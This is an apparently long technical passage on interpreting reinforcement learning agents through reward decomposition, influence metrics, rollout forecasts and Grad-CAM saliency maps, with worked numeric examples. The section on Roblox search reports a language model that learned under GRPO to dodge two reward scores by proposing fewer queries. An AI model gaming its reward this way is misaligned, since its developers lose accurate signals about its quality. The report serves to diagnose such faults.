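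Some of HRA's estimates could not be right, because components that could only bring penalties, such as the one for velocity, had large positive Q-values. The researchers traced the error to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the network's weights. Adam's adaptive step sizes can push a penalty's estimate slightly above zero early in training, and the error can grow because later updates use that estimate as part of their target. The error would have been hard to notice in a single Q-value for the total reward.

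However, the velocity term is a poor choice for this test in the standard lander. *lunar_lander.py* computes the shaping reward as the change in a score that falls as distance, speed and tilt increase, so slowing down earns points and a positive velocity value can be correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues used a modified simulator and describe their velocity term as a pure penalty.

### How far a component moves the action

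With a continuous throttle there is no obvious second action to subtract. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a component's influence, meaning how far the preferred action would move if that component were removed. Ideally, one would train a new agent without the component and compare the two policies, but this takes a full training run for every component. A cheaper version keeps the trained agent, leaves component $i$ out of the sum and looks for the new best action. MacGlashan and colleagues simplify this once more and compare only the gradients at the action $\bar a$ that the policy currently takes:

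$$I_i(s) = \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \right\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the sum without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Since the full sum and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only in component $i$, the formula measures how steeply that component's weighted Q-value changes as the action changes. Dividing this measure by its sum over all components gives the component's fractional influence.

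A component can be large and have no influence on the agent's choice. Suppose the agent chooses a throttle $a$ between 0 and 1, and the value of each choice is the sum of three components. Survival contributes 100 at any throttle, speed contributes $-10(a-0.7)^2$, and fuel contributes $-2a$. The best throttle is 0.6, and it stays 0.6 without the survival component, because survival adds the same amount at every throttle. Without fuel the best throttle is 0.7, and without speed it is 0.

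This example also shows a weakness of the gradient version. At a throttle of 0.6, the slopes of speed and fuel are +2 and −2, so the formula gives them equal influence, even though removing speed moves the best throttle six times as far as removing fuel does. The slopes sum to zero at any exact optimum inside the allowed range. Fractional influence therefore indicates which components affect the action, but only roughly how much each one matters.

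MacGlashan and colleagues tracked the metric through an episode of the harder walking course. The reward for forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two moments, first when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit and later when it had got stuck. In the second case, the dominance of the falling penalty suggested that the agent was standing still to avoid a fall. A designer who knows that the obstacle is passable could take this as a sign that the agent needs more exploration.

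In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged influence over ten training runs. Early in training, the crash penalty had high influence and the landing reward had almost none. The crash penalty lost its influence as training went on, but the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity remained influential throughout, which they interpret as a possible over-reliance on shaping. This agrees with the 2019 finding, even though the algorithm was different and the throttles were continuous. But the two methods share a limitation, since influence also concerns small changes to a single action.

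### Diagnosing faults in training

MacGlashan and colleagues used component values and influence to find three kinds of fault. In Lunar Lander, most component predictions matched the rewards the agent later collected, but the landing prediction stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen. The simulator awards the landing bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs don't change in between. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 points is worth about 78 when it is 25 steps away and nearly 100 just before it arrives, but a network that receives identical inputs predicts the same value at each step.

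The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. They trained one prediction network with it and one without it on 2,000 recorded episodes, then tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. Adding the input reduced the root mean squared error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns from 0.521 to 0.996. Both networks predicted the returns of an existing policy, so the experiment did not test whether the input improves landings.

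The second fault was also a wrong sign, this time in the crash predictions, which wavered around zero and were sometimes positive once the agent had learned to land. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training target for this component at zero and penalised positive predictions, which kept the estimates negative. The agent landed no better, but its charts were easier to interpret. The fault was most pronounced when the researchers cut the agent's memory from a million steps to 20,000, and their published comparison uses the smaller memory.

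On the harder walking course, the problem was exploration. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to avoid falling by standing still. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than forward progress, and the predicted reward for progress was close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. In ten runs of each method, agents trained this way made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps than agents with a constant weight. The researchers report that the weight approached 1 after a million steps, but their published constants would bring it there after about 10,000, so the schedule is worth plotting before use.

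These were demonstrations on familiar problems, and the researchers acknowledge that their agent eventually learns both tasks without any of the remedies. The demonstrations show that a designer can use component values to find a specific fault, but they don't show how much time this saves on an unfamiliar task.

### Checks before trusting a chart

The quickest check is whether the components add up. The component rewards should sum to the original reward, including on the last step of an episode. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the final −100 or +100 replaces that step's other rewards, so code that still returns shaping and fuel there will be wrong by those amounts. The component Q-values should likewise sum to the total the agent uses to rank its actions, including the entropy bonus if the agent is SAC-D. Even when the sums are correct, the components can contain errors that cancel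 out.

The sign of a component's Q-value can reveal some of those errors. In MO-Gymnasium's lander, the fuel reward is listed as between −1 and 0, so a positive Q-value for fuel is an error. The shaping reward can take any value, so the check doesn't apply to it. Nor does it apply to the difference between two actions' Q-values, which can have either sign even when both Q-values are negative.

A more demanding test compares the Q-values with the rewards the agent receives. The tester starts from the state in question, forces the first action, lets the trained policy finish the episode and records the discounted reward in each component. The average over many rollouts should match the component Q-values. Both actions need testing, because the agent may have rarely tried the rejected one in training. Rare events also require many rollouts. If an immediate crash has a 1% chance and a 100-point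 penalty, the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 1 point, which is as large as the expected penalty.

Rollouts can replace learned component values. *TalkToAgent* simulates what follows an action by a trained SAC agent that controls water levels in a four-tank system, then splits the resulting reward by component and by time. In one case, the agent first corrected the level in one tank and only later corrected both. The method needs a simulator but no retraining. Lin and colleagues object that explanations from simulation can be resource-intensive or impossible to obtain, and that they are not sound because the agent did not use the simulated numbers to choose. The objection holds for explaining the choice, but the rollouts' independence is an advantage for checking a forecast, because the check should reveal mismatches of the kind HRA produces.

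Comparing the charts of several agents trained from different random seeds also helps. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks with different seeds to copy the same expert, and used formal verification to find those that behaved identically. Some of these still differed in which input features mattered most to their outputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that, in deep learning more widely, how much explanations vary depends on the source of randomness. Shuffling the training data, for example, left them relatively consistent.

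Both results concern the importance of inputs. Component values are easier to judge because the true component Q-values depend only on the policy, the environment and the discount factor, not on the network's internals. If two agents behave identically but their charts disagree, at least one chart contains an estimation error. Both charts may be correct when the agents behave differently, but an explanation drawn from one agent's chart then applies only to that agent.

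## When the reward or the agent does not allow a decomposition

The charts in the preceding section came from agents whose designers split the reward into components before training, and whose Q-values were sums of component Q-values. Many agents meet neither condition. Most workarounds replace one requirement with another, such as a simulator or a list of hand-chosen features, and some change what the explanation is about.

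### Rewards with nothing to add up

A board game may give 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. This reward has no terms to separate, but a designer can still split it by how the game ends. For example, if a player can win by destroying either of two enemy bases, a win in the upper lane and a win in the lower lane can be separate components. The chart then shows how the agent expects to win, but not what a particular move contributes to the win, which is usually what people want to know.

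In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note that the reward in most robotic tasks likewise indicates only success or failure. They built rewards from the properties of objects instead. A simulated robot arm earned up to 1 point for an object's colour, depending on its place in the rainbow, and 1 point for picking up a cube rather than a bowl. A simulated drone earned 1 point for landing on a flat surface and 1 for landing on a coloured one. Each reward component had its own network, which gave every pixel of an overhead image a Q-value for grasping or landing at that spot. The agent chose the pixel with the highest total Q-value across components. Over ten runs, the arm made the best possible choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward, so splitting the reward did not reduce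 performance.

Choosing a spot is also easier to explain than choosing a small movement. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, "move left" doesn't show which one the robot is trying to reach.

Lu and colleagues passed the component values to ChatGPT, which answered questions about them in plain language. Their printed example contains an error. The arm chose a point on a blue cube, with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, over another point with 0.577 and 0.426. The differences are −0.02 for colour and +0.09 for shape, but the prompt gives the shape difference as −0.09, which would make the chosen point worse in both respects.

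The researchers concede that their approach assumes the sub-rewards are already implicit in the task. If they aren't, adding them changes the task, and the chart explains an agent that learned the changed task.

Other rewards have several components that aren't added together. Suppose a delivery robot's reward is its speed multiplied by the share of the cargo that arrives intact. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but it can also change which action is best. An action that gives a reward of 9 or 1 with equal probability averages 5, so it is better than one that always gives 4. On a logarithmic scale, the first action is equivalent to a certain reward of 3, so the second becomes the better choice.

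Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point if its scores for speed and neatness total at least 10, and the scores are 6 and 5. If either score were removed, it would earn nothing. The credit could go entirely to speed, entirely to neatness or half to each, and the reward function doesn't determine which split is right. It is safest to keep a product or threshold as a single component and split only the terms that the environment actually adds together.

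A reward learned from human preferences has no visible terms. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a neural network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The network returns one number, even though people may have had many reasons for their preferences. A designer who wants components has to collect separate judgements on each criterion, train a reward network for each and choose weights to combine their outputs. This multiplies the labelling work, and the weighted sum may not match people's overall preferences.

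### The split is a choice

Even a reward that is a sum allows more than one split, and the explanation depends on which one the designer picks. In the five-component example of the preceding section, action 1 led action 2 by 4 points. Suppose the designer had combined distance from the pad (+6) and angle (−7) into one component called "position", with a difference of −1:

| Split | Differences | Advantages in the MSX | Disadvantages in the MSX |
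|---|---|---|---|
| Five components | Distance +6, velocity +5, crash +3, angle −7, fuel −3 | Distance, velocity | Angle |
| Four components | Velocity +5, crash +3, position −1, fuel −3 | Velocity | Fuel |

The disadvantages now total 4 instead of 10, so velocity alone outweighs them. Removing velocity leaves no advantage. A single disadvantage is therefore enough to show that velocity is necessary, and the procedure picks the largest, fuel. The agent, its total Q-values and its preference are the same as before, but the reader no longer learns that the agent accepted a loss of 7 points on the craft's angle.

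A split can also mislead by adding detail. A designer could divide the crash component's +3 into +13 and −10. The parts would still add up to the total, so the sum check can't detect such an artificial split.

One safeguard is to fix the components before looking at any charts and then try several coarser groupings. Grouping requires no training, because the Q-value of a merged component is the sum of its parts' Q-values, though splitting a component usually does. A reason that appears in several sensible groupings deserves more weight than one that appears in only one. In the example, velocity is the only component that appears in both explanations.

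### Splits that a program finds

Researchers have also tried to find the components automatically. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tests such a method on a grid where an agent gets 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for colliding with a monster. The method observes only the total reward, which can be split in infinitely many ways, including into two equal halves or with everything in one part and nothing in the other.

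RD2 chooses among these splits based on the state features that each part depends on, such as the monster's position. Each part should depend on as few features as possible, and no part's features should all be included in another's. For each part, RD2 learns a set of weights between 0 and 1, called a mask, that suppresses irrelevant features. It also learns a network that predicts the part's reward from the remaining features. Training penalises predictions that don't add up to the observed reward, masks that let too many features through and masks that overlap too much.

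In the grid, the learned parts matched the treasure and the monster. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, the same as when it did neither, but RD2 predicted parts of 1.92 and −1.84. In the Atari game *UpNDown*, which gives 3 points for hitting a flag and 2 for jumping on a car, one part came to represent flags and the other cars.

The method suits these rewards because they come from different objects. In other problems, people may not recognise the parts it finds, and someone still has to work out what each part stands for. Taken strictly, the rule about features would even exclude the lander's fuel cost. That cost depends only on the action, so it needs no state features, let alone one that the other parts don't use. Lin, Yang and colleagues wanted agents to learn faster, and a component can help with that even if it has no clear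 meaning.

Grimm and Singh proposed another approach in 2019, which looks for parts of the reward such that an agent pursuing one part collects reward only from that part. Lin, Yang and colleagues object that a program must be able to reset the environment to any state for this approach to work.

If the reward exists as readable code, a language model can split it into terms and name them, as GPT-4.1 does in *TalkToAgent*. The test was easy because the reward for the water tanks already had three visible terms: the squared level errors of two tanks and a penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. *TalkToAgent* reports that the system chose the right explanation tool for 97.5% of user questions with GPT-4.1 and a few examples, but it gives no accuracy figure for the reward splits. The prompt for the model that reviews generated code mentions only alternative policies, not reward splits. A programmer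 should therefore run the sum check to catch missing or duplicated terms, and read the names, since the sum check can't verify them.

### Agents that learned only a total

A good split of the reward doesn't help directly if the agent has learned only total Q-values, because the component values can't be recovered from the total alone. A Q-value of 4, for example, could be the sum of 4 and 0 or of 2 and 2.

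*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a similar result about future states. Its example is a two-move game. The first move leads up or down, and on either side the better second move earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Because both routes can earn 2 points, the value of the starting state doesn't show which one the agent will take.

Yau and colleagues' theorem states that post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any problem with several optimal policies. The proof shows only that, in such a problem, no one can reliably infer the expected future states from the value estimate alone. It doesn't address reward components, although the same example would work for them if the upper route gave rewards of (2, 0) and the lower one (0, 2). It also doesn't apply to someone who can run the trained policy in a simulator to see where the agent goes. The paper's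 conclusion that "no post-hoc method could generate such explanations" is therefore too broad if those methods include simulation. Yau and colleagues answer that a simulation shows how the agent behaves now, whereas they want to know what it learned to expect during training.

To record those expectations, they train a "belief map" alongside the Q-values. For each action in each state, the map $H(s,a)$ lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. Its update copies the Q-learning update but counts visits instead of rewards:

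$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the update, $a^+$ is the greedy action in the next state $s'$, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ has a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the agent's Q-value. If the agent stores the expected visits and Q-values in tables that start at zero, this equality holds exactly throughout training because every update preserves it.

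In a game where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different, equally good routes. This is the ambiguity from the proof, and the agent's Q-values alone would not have shown it.

Belief maps can also produce component Q-values. With $R_c$ as the reward in component $c$,

$$Q_c(s,a) = \sum_{x,u} H(s,a)[x,u]\, R_c(x,u)$$

where $x$ and $u$ run over all states and actions. The designer could therefore choose the split after training, or try several. But the maps are feasible only for small problems. Yau and colleagues divided a pole-balancing task into 162 states, and with two actions the network already had to output 648 numbers for every input. They acknowledge that the method suits problems with few dimensions. Neural networks also lose the exact match with the Q-values because they start from random weights.

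### Forecasting the components from rollouts

For an agent that is already trained, the practical approach is to run it and record the rewards it receives. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for controllers in computer networks. In its main example, the agent streams a video in chunks a few seconds long and chooses the bitrate of each chunk, which determines the picture quality. The reward is a weighted sum of three components: quality, changes in quality and stalling.

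The researchers compared two moments with very similar recent histories. The controller chose medium quality at one and high quality at the other. They first tried LIME, a common method that ranks input features by their influence on a decision. For both moments and both options, it ranked the same features highly: recent chunk sizes, transmission times and the amount of video in the buffer. The component forecasts did explain the difference, because they indicated that high quality would probably cause stalling at the first moment but not at the second. This is only one pair of moments and one feature-ranking method, but it illustrates how two decisions can depend on the same inputs and differ in their expected consequences.

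CrystalBox produces its forecasts in four steps:

1. Run the finished controller in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, called traces. Some runs follow the controller throughout. Others begin with an exploratory action, so that the data also covers actions the controller would reject.
2. For each state and action, add up the discounted reward that the controller went on to receive in each component.
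3. Train a separate network to predict these totals from the state and the action. Instead of the raw state, it uses the controller's internal representation, which makes learning easier.
4. To explain a decision, compare the predictions for the chosen action and an alternative.

The controller doesn't change. The method also works with continuous actions. The second test used a controller that adjusts how fast a computer sends data, with components for throughput, delay and lost data.

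Patel and colleagues tested the predictions on held-out traces. They compared CrystalBox with two methods that simulate possible futures, one using randomly chosen traces and the other using traces similar to recent conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest errors for every component in both applications, for both chosen and rejected actions. The researchers show these errors only in charts. The differences were smaller across the full set of video traces, most of which came from fast connections. The advantage was clearer for rare events. The simulation methods missed every long stall that followed the controller's own actions, while CrystalBox detected stalls well and raised few false alarms. It also responded in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the simulation methods.

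The forecasts also helped the researchers adjust the reward. With a weight of 100 on stalling, the controller lowered the bitrate in seemingly good conditions mainly because of the stalling penalty. With weights of 25 and 10, it lowered the bitrate less often in such conditions, and stalling was less often the reason.

CrystalBox needs a reward that is already a sum of separate terms, a simulator and a supply of traces. It also relies on dense rewards, which are informative at every step. In a maze or a game of chess, where the reward comes at the end, the totals from individual runs vary so much that learning to predict them is far harder. Training the predictor together with the controller did not help, and giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse without improving the forecasts. Patel and colleagues suspect this is because the correct totals keep changing while the controller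 is still learning.

#### What the policy will earn and what the agent estimated

If the simulator is accurate, rollouts predict the reward the policy will earn. This can differ from what the agent estimated when it chose its action, as it did for the lander trained with HRA. Rollouts would have predicted that agent's crash, but its component values, though wrong, showed why it left the main engine off.

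In a blackjack example from Yau and colleagues, an agent that learned from a small, fixed set of past games overestimated its risk of going bust after drawing another card, so it stopped drawing too early. The belief map shows this exaggerated risk, which a developer needs to know about to correct the training, whereas simulated games show how often the agent really goes bust.

In many actor-critic agents, the critic estimates the value of a state but not of each action, so there is no estimate for each action to compare with the forecast. Rollouts can still show users what each action would lead to. But a bar labelled "stalling" then shows a consequence of the action, and calling it the agent's reason requires further evidence.

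### Q-values that are not sums

Decomposed Q-learning also requires the agent to rank its actions by a plain sum. Lin and colleagues, whose extension of the MSX to non-linear agents appears in the preceding section, removed this requirement with their embedded self-prediction model. The designer lists features that are meaningful to people, whether or not the reward mentions them. One part of the network predicts the discounted total of each feature after each action, assuming that the agent then follows its greedy policy. Another part, the combining function $C$, turns these predictions into a Q-value:

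$$Q(s,a) = C\big(F_1(s,a), \ldots, F_n(s,a)\big)$$

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are reward components and $C$ adds them up. A non-linear $C$ can also learn products and thresholds, and the model can use informative features even if the only reward is for winning. Integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes, explains a preference by dividing the difference in Q-values among the features.

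The combining function learns from the reward, as in an ordinary deep Q-network, while the feature predictions learn from the features that the agent encounters. The training is circular because the policy depends on the predictions and the predictions describe the policy. Lin and colleagues proved that a tabular version converges if the features carry enough information and the program waits long enough between target updates. The neural version has no such guarantee, but they compared its predictions with simulated outcomes and found small errors at the end of training.

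Their hardest test was Tug of War, a two-player game they built in StarCraft II. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that send units down one of two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. The reward depends only on winning or losing, and there are thousands of possible actions. One agent learned to predict 17 features, including the damage that each type of unit would do to each base. Over ten training runs, it consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% against the opponent it trained with. A network of the same shape that didn't learn to predict the features failed to learn the game, probably because it had to compress all its information into 17 numbers without guidance on what they should represent.

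The explanations revealed a weakness in this agent when it met a new opponent. A large enemy force was attacking in the lower lane, and the agent had enough money to defend itself but bought only one building. According to the explanation, the main reason was the damage it expected to inflict later in the upper lane. The agent also predicted that more buildings would protect the lower base, but it gave this less weight and lost the game. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and they suggest using more varied opponents.

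The researchers found another fault in a CartPole agent, which pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Near the right end of the track, the agent pushed the cart back towards safety, and the explanation cited the cart's position. When the researchers mirrored the situation, the agent pushed the cart towards the left end, where it would fail, and the explanation cited the pole's angle. This suggested that the agent needed more training near the left boundary.

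In exchange for this flexibility, the designer has to choose the features, and the explanation is limited to them. The combining function is still opaque, so a bar can show that damage in the upper lane raised the Q-value without showing why the effect was so large. The bars also depend on how the combining function behaves at points between the two actions' predicted feature values, and those points may describe futures that can't occur. The researchers chose these examples themselves and did not test whether the explanations help other people find faults.

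### Splitting by time

Some rewards are proper sums but have only one component. In CartPole the agent gets 1 point for every step until the episode ends, so a reward chart contains a single bar. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Q-value of 50 could mean that the pole will certainly fall after 69 steps, or that it has an even chance of falling almost at once and will otherwise stay up.

Splitting the Q-value by time distinguishes the two. In the first case the expected reward is 1 at each of the next 69 steps and then 0. In the second it is about 0.5 at every step. If $q_k(s,a)$ is the reward expected $k$ steps after the action, then

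$$q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{k} \gamma^k q_k(s,a)$$

and $q_0$ is the expected immediate reward. An agent can therefore learn the reward expected in five steps from the next state's estimate for four steps, much as it learns ordinary Q-values.

The number of outputs grows quickly. For each of the lander's four actions and eight reward components, a network would need one output for each of 50 time steps and one for everything later, or 4 × 8 × 51 = 1,632 outputs in total. At a discount factor of 0.99, those 50 steps would account for only about 40% of the value of a constant, unending reward. Grouping time steps into longer intervals would require fewer outputs but give less detail about timing.

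*TalkToAgent* notes that two methods for splitting Q-values by time, one by Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) and the other by Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), require retraining the agent. The method of Towers and colleagues decomposes the agent's estimator of future rewards, so it only works for agents that have one. *TalkToAgent* itself simulates only the most probable future. This is adequate for water tanks that respond predictably, but for a pole with an even chance of falling, it would show either a fall or a steady pole and hide the uncertainty.

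Someone could also train time-split values for a finished policy on recorded runs, as CrystalBox does for reward components. These values would again describe the rewards the policy receives, not the agent's own estimates of them.

### Language models trained on several scores

Developers also train language models on several scores at once. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn a player's query into a plan for a search engine. The reward is the average of seven scores, including scores for the plan's format, how well it reflects the player's intent and the relevance of the games found.

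The training methods don't learn a Q-value, so reward decomposition has no estimate of future reward to split, although this problem looks well suited to it. One of the methods, GRPO, samples several complete answers to the same query and favours those that score above the group's average. These scores can still show in what respects one answer beat another, but they are given after the answer is finished and don't show what led the model to write a particular word.

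The separate scores can still expose faults in training. One score applies only if the plan proposes additional search queries, and another only if it runs a search. A score that doesn't apply is left out of the average. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 0.614 on additional queries, and leaving out that score would raise the mean of its seven scores from about 0.82 to about 0.86. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid both scores by proposing fewer additional queries and labelling more queries as needing no search. When Choi and colleagues rescaled each score separately before combining them, the avoidance stopped, but the search results became substantially worse.

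## Computing a Grad-CAM map for an agent's action

Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network and access to its gradients. The reward doesn't have to split into components, and the agent doesn't have to have learned Q-values. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for image classifiers and presented it in 2017. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it shows which region raised the network's score for "cat" and which raised the score for "dog". The method works for any output with a gradient, such as the score for a word in a caption. For an agent, the action's score replaces the class score.

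### The calculation

1. Feed the image to the trained network and keep the feature maps $M^1, M^2, \ldots$ of one convolutional layer.
2. Choose a target score $y$, such as the logit of the action that the agent took.
3. Compute the gradient of $y$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average it over the cells of each map. This average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
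5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as a heatmap.

Steps 3 to 5 in symbols, with $Z$ as the number of cells in a feature map, are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial M^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k M^k\right)$$

Each Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and a backward pass only as far as the chosen layer, so computing a map for every frame of a game is practical.

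The averaging in step 3 matters more for agents than for many classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM reproduces an older method, CAM, for classifiers that average each feature map and pass the averages straight to the output. In such a network, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing. The usual Atari network connects each cell separately to a fully connected layer, so an object can raise an action's score in one place and lower it in another. Suppose a feature map responds to enemies, and its gradient for "move right" is +1 in the left half of the screen and −1 in the right half. The average is zero, so this feature map adds nothing to the heatmap no matter where the enemy is, even though the enemy's position determines whether moving right is a good idea.

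### Two objects and two actions

Setting negative values to zero can also hide the reason for a choice. Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first responds to an object at the top left of the image, the second to an object at the bottom right:

$$M^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are 0.5 and −1 for action $a$, and 0.5 and 1 for action $b$. The weighted sums are

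$$0.5M^1 - M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0.5M^1 + M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

After step 5, the heatmap for $a$ shows only the top-left object, which contributes 2 to both actions and so doesn't affect the choice between them. The bottom-right object determines the choice because it counts for $b$ and against $a$, but it no longer appears in the map for $a$. The map for $b$ shows both objects equally brightly, so it doesn't show that only one of them affects the choice.

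The remedy is to use the difference between the two scores as the target. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the weights simply subtract:

| Target score | Weights | Top left | Bottom right | Visible in the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5, −1 | 2 | −2 | Top-left object |
| $b$ | 0.5, 1 | 2 | 2 | Both objects |
| $a$ minus $b$ | 0, −2 | 0 | −4 | Nothing |
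| $b$ minus $a$ | 0, 2 | 0 | 4 | Bottom-right object |

The blank map is correct because neither object favours $a$ over $b$. Someone who computed only that direction might think the method had failed, so it helps to compute both. The subtraction has to come before step 5, because step 5 removes the −2 in the sum for $a$. Subtracting the finished heatmaps would therefore give 2 at the bottom right instead of 4.

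Selvaraju and colleagues' counterfactual explanations are another way to recover negative evidence. They reverse the sign of the gradient, so the map shows regions whose removal would raise the target score. For $a$, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map shows the bottom-right object. The method works in this example, but it would also highlight an object that lowered the scores of both actions equally.

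Grad-CAM discards negative values because, in a photograph, they usually belong to another category. In Selvaraju and colleagues' tests of how well the maps located objects, omitting this step raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. For an agent, however, negative values can help explain a choice, since an enemy that makes moving right a bad idea is also a reason to move left.

### Which score to explain

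An actor-critic agent offers a choice between an action's logit and its probability. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, used the probability. With two actions, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial M} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(1-\pi(a)\bigr)\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial M} - \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial M}\right)$$

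where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the logits. The last factor is the gradient of the difference between them, so the probability already compares the two actions. But the factor in front of it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. It is 0.25 when the probability is 50%, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. If the two objects in the example fully determine the logits, these are 0 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. Action $b$ then has a probability of 98.2%, and the bottom-right cell of its map falls from 4 to about 0.07. Rescaling the map restores its brightness, unless the values have become too small for the computer to calculate accurately. With more than two actions, the probability compares $a$ with an average over all actions, weighted by how likely each one is.

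The logit doesn't fade in this way, but an object that adds the same amount to every logit would appear in every action's map without influencing the policy. The action probabilities would stay the same. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because shared amounts cancel and no shrinking factor appears.

For a deep Q-network, the natural target is an action's Q-value or the difference between two actions' Q-values. Some of these networks are "dueling" networks, which estimate the state value and the actions' advantages in separate streams of layers, then combine them into Q-values. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state value. The state value is the same for every action, so the difference between two actions' Q-values equals the difference between their advantages.

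A map for the state value instead shows what in the image makes the agent's prospects look good or bad. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, an almost empty oxygen bar lowers the value of every action. The bar may therefore dominate the value map without explaining why the agent turned left.

If the agent has learned component Q-values from images, Grad-CAM can also target each component. For a lander, a map of the difference in the crash component between doing nothing and firing the engine would show which parts of the image made doing nothing look more dangerous.

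### The layer, the stacked frames and the colour scale

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend using the last convolutional layer, and found that maps from earlier layers located objects progressively worse. But in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) got their best maps from the first layer for every agent and Atari game they tried.

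The size of the objects probably explains much of this disagreement. A cat can fill half a photograph, whereas the ball in an Atari game is a few pixels wide. The last layer of the Atari network described earlier has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 12 × 12 pixels once the map is enlarged. The first layer's 20 × 20 grid places the ball far more precisely, but its filters respond only to small patterns, so a bright spot there is weaker evidence that the network recognised a ball. The two groups also judged their maps differently, one by whether they located labelled objects in photographs and the other by looking at game videos. Picking whichever layer gives the best-looking map favours maps that match the viewer's expectations, so it is safer to fix the layer in advance or show the maps from all layers.

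The first convolutional layer mixes an Atari agent's stacked frames, so Grad-CAM produces one map for the whole stack. When this map is laid over the newest frame, it can highlight an empty spot where the ball was three frames ago. Rosynski and colleagues considered this an advantage because the trail shows that earlier frames matter too. Methods that carry the gradient back to the pixels give a separate map for each frame.

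The heatmap should also be overlaid on the image the network received, which is not always the one on the screen. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, by Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, mentions that shrinking and cropping the screen removes the score display in most games. In those games, a highlight over the score on the full screen would be an error in the overlay.

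Finally, the values need a colour scale. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives every frame a bright spot, even one where the gradients are a hundred times weaker than usual. Using a single scale for the whole video preserves the differences between frames but can make most of them look empty. Rosynski and colleagues compared the two options for maps of pixel gradients. Scaling by frame made the video flicker, while scaling by video gave smoother transitions but left some situations faint. They interpreted the faint ones as situations the agent had rarely visited. Confident action probabilities would also make a map faint, so this interpretation is safer when the target is a value or a logit. A blank map needs special handling under either option, because dividing by a maximum near zero makes rounding errors show up as bright regions.

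### Early maps of games and a drone

Grad-CAM was first applied to agents between 2018 and 2020, and several of these studies compared a good policy with a worse one. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated drone to collect cubes by moving left, forward or right. For their best policy, the map highlighted the nearest cube most strongly and the next cube less so. They also printed the action probabilities in the corner of each picture. This is useful for their barely trained policy, which gave all three actions about the same probability wherever the cubes were. Without those numbers, a viewer could easily think its maps explained its choices. A third policy had learned never to go left. Its map highlighted the horizon most strongly and showed no response to a cube on the left.

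De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same recorded frames of Pong and Breakout to compare an actor-critic agent's network at three stages of training. When the network had random weights, most of the Pong screen looked important. After it learned to predict a human player's moves, it responded mainly to the paddles, which makes sense because the paddle moves with the player's action. After reinforcement learning, it responded mainly to the ball and more weakly to the paddles.

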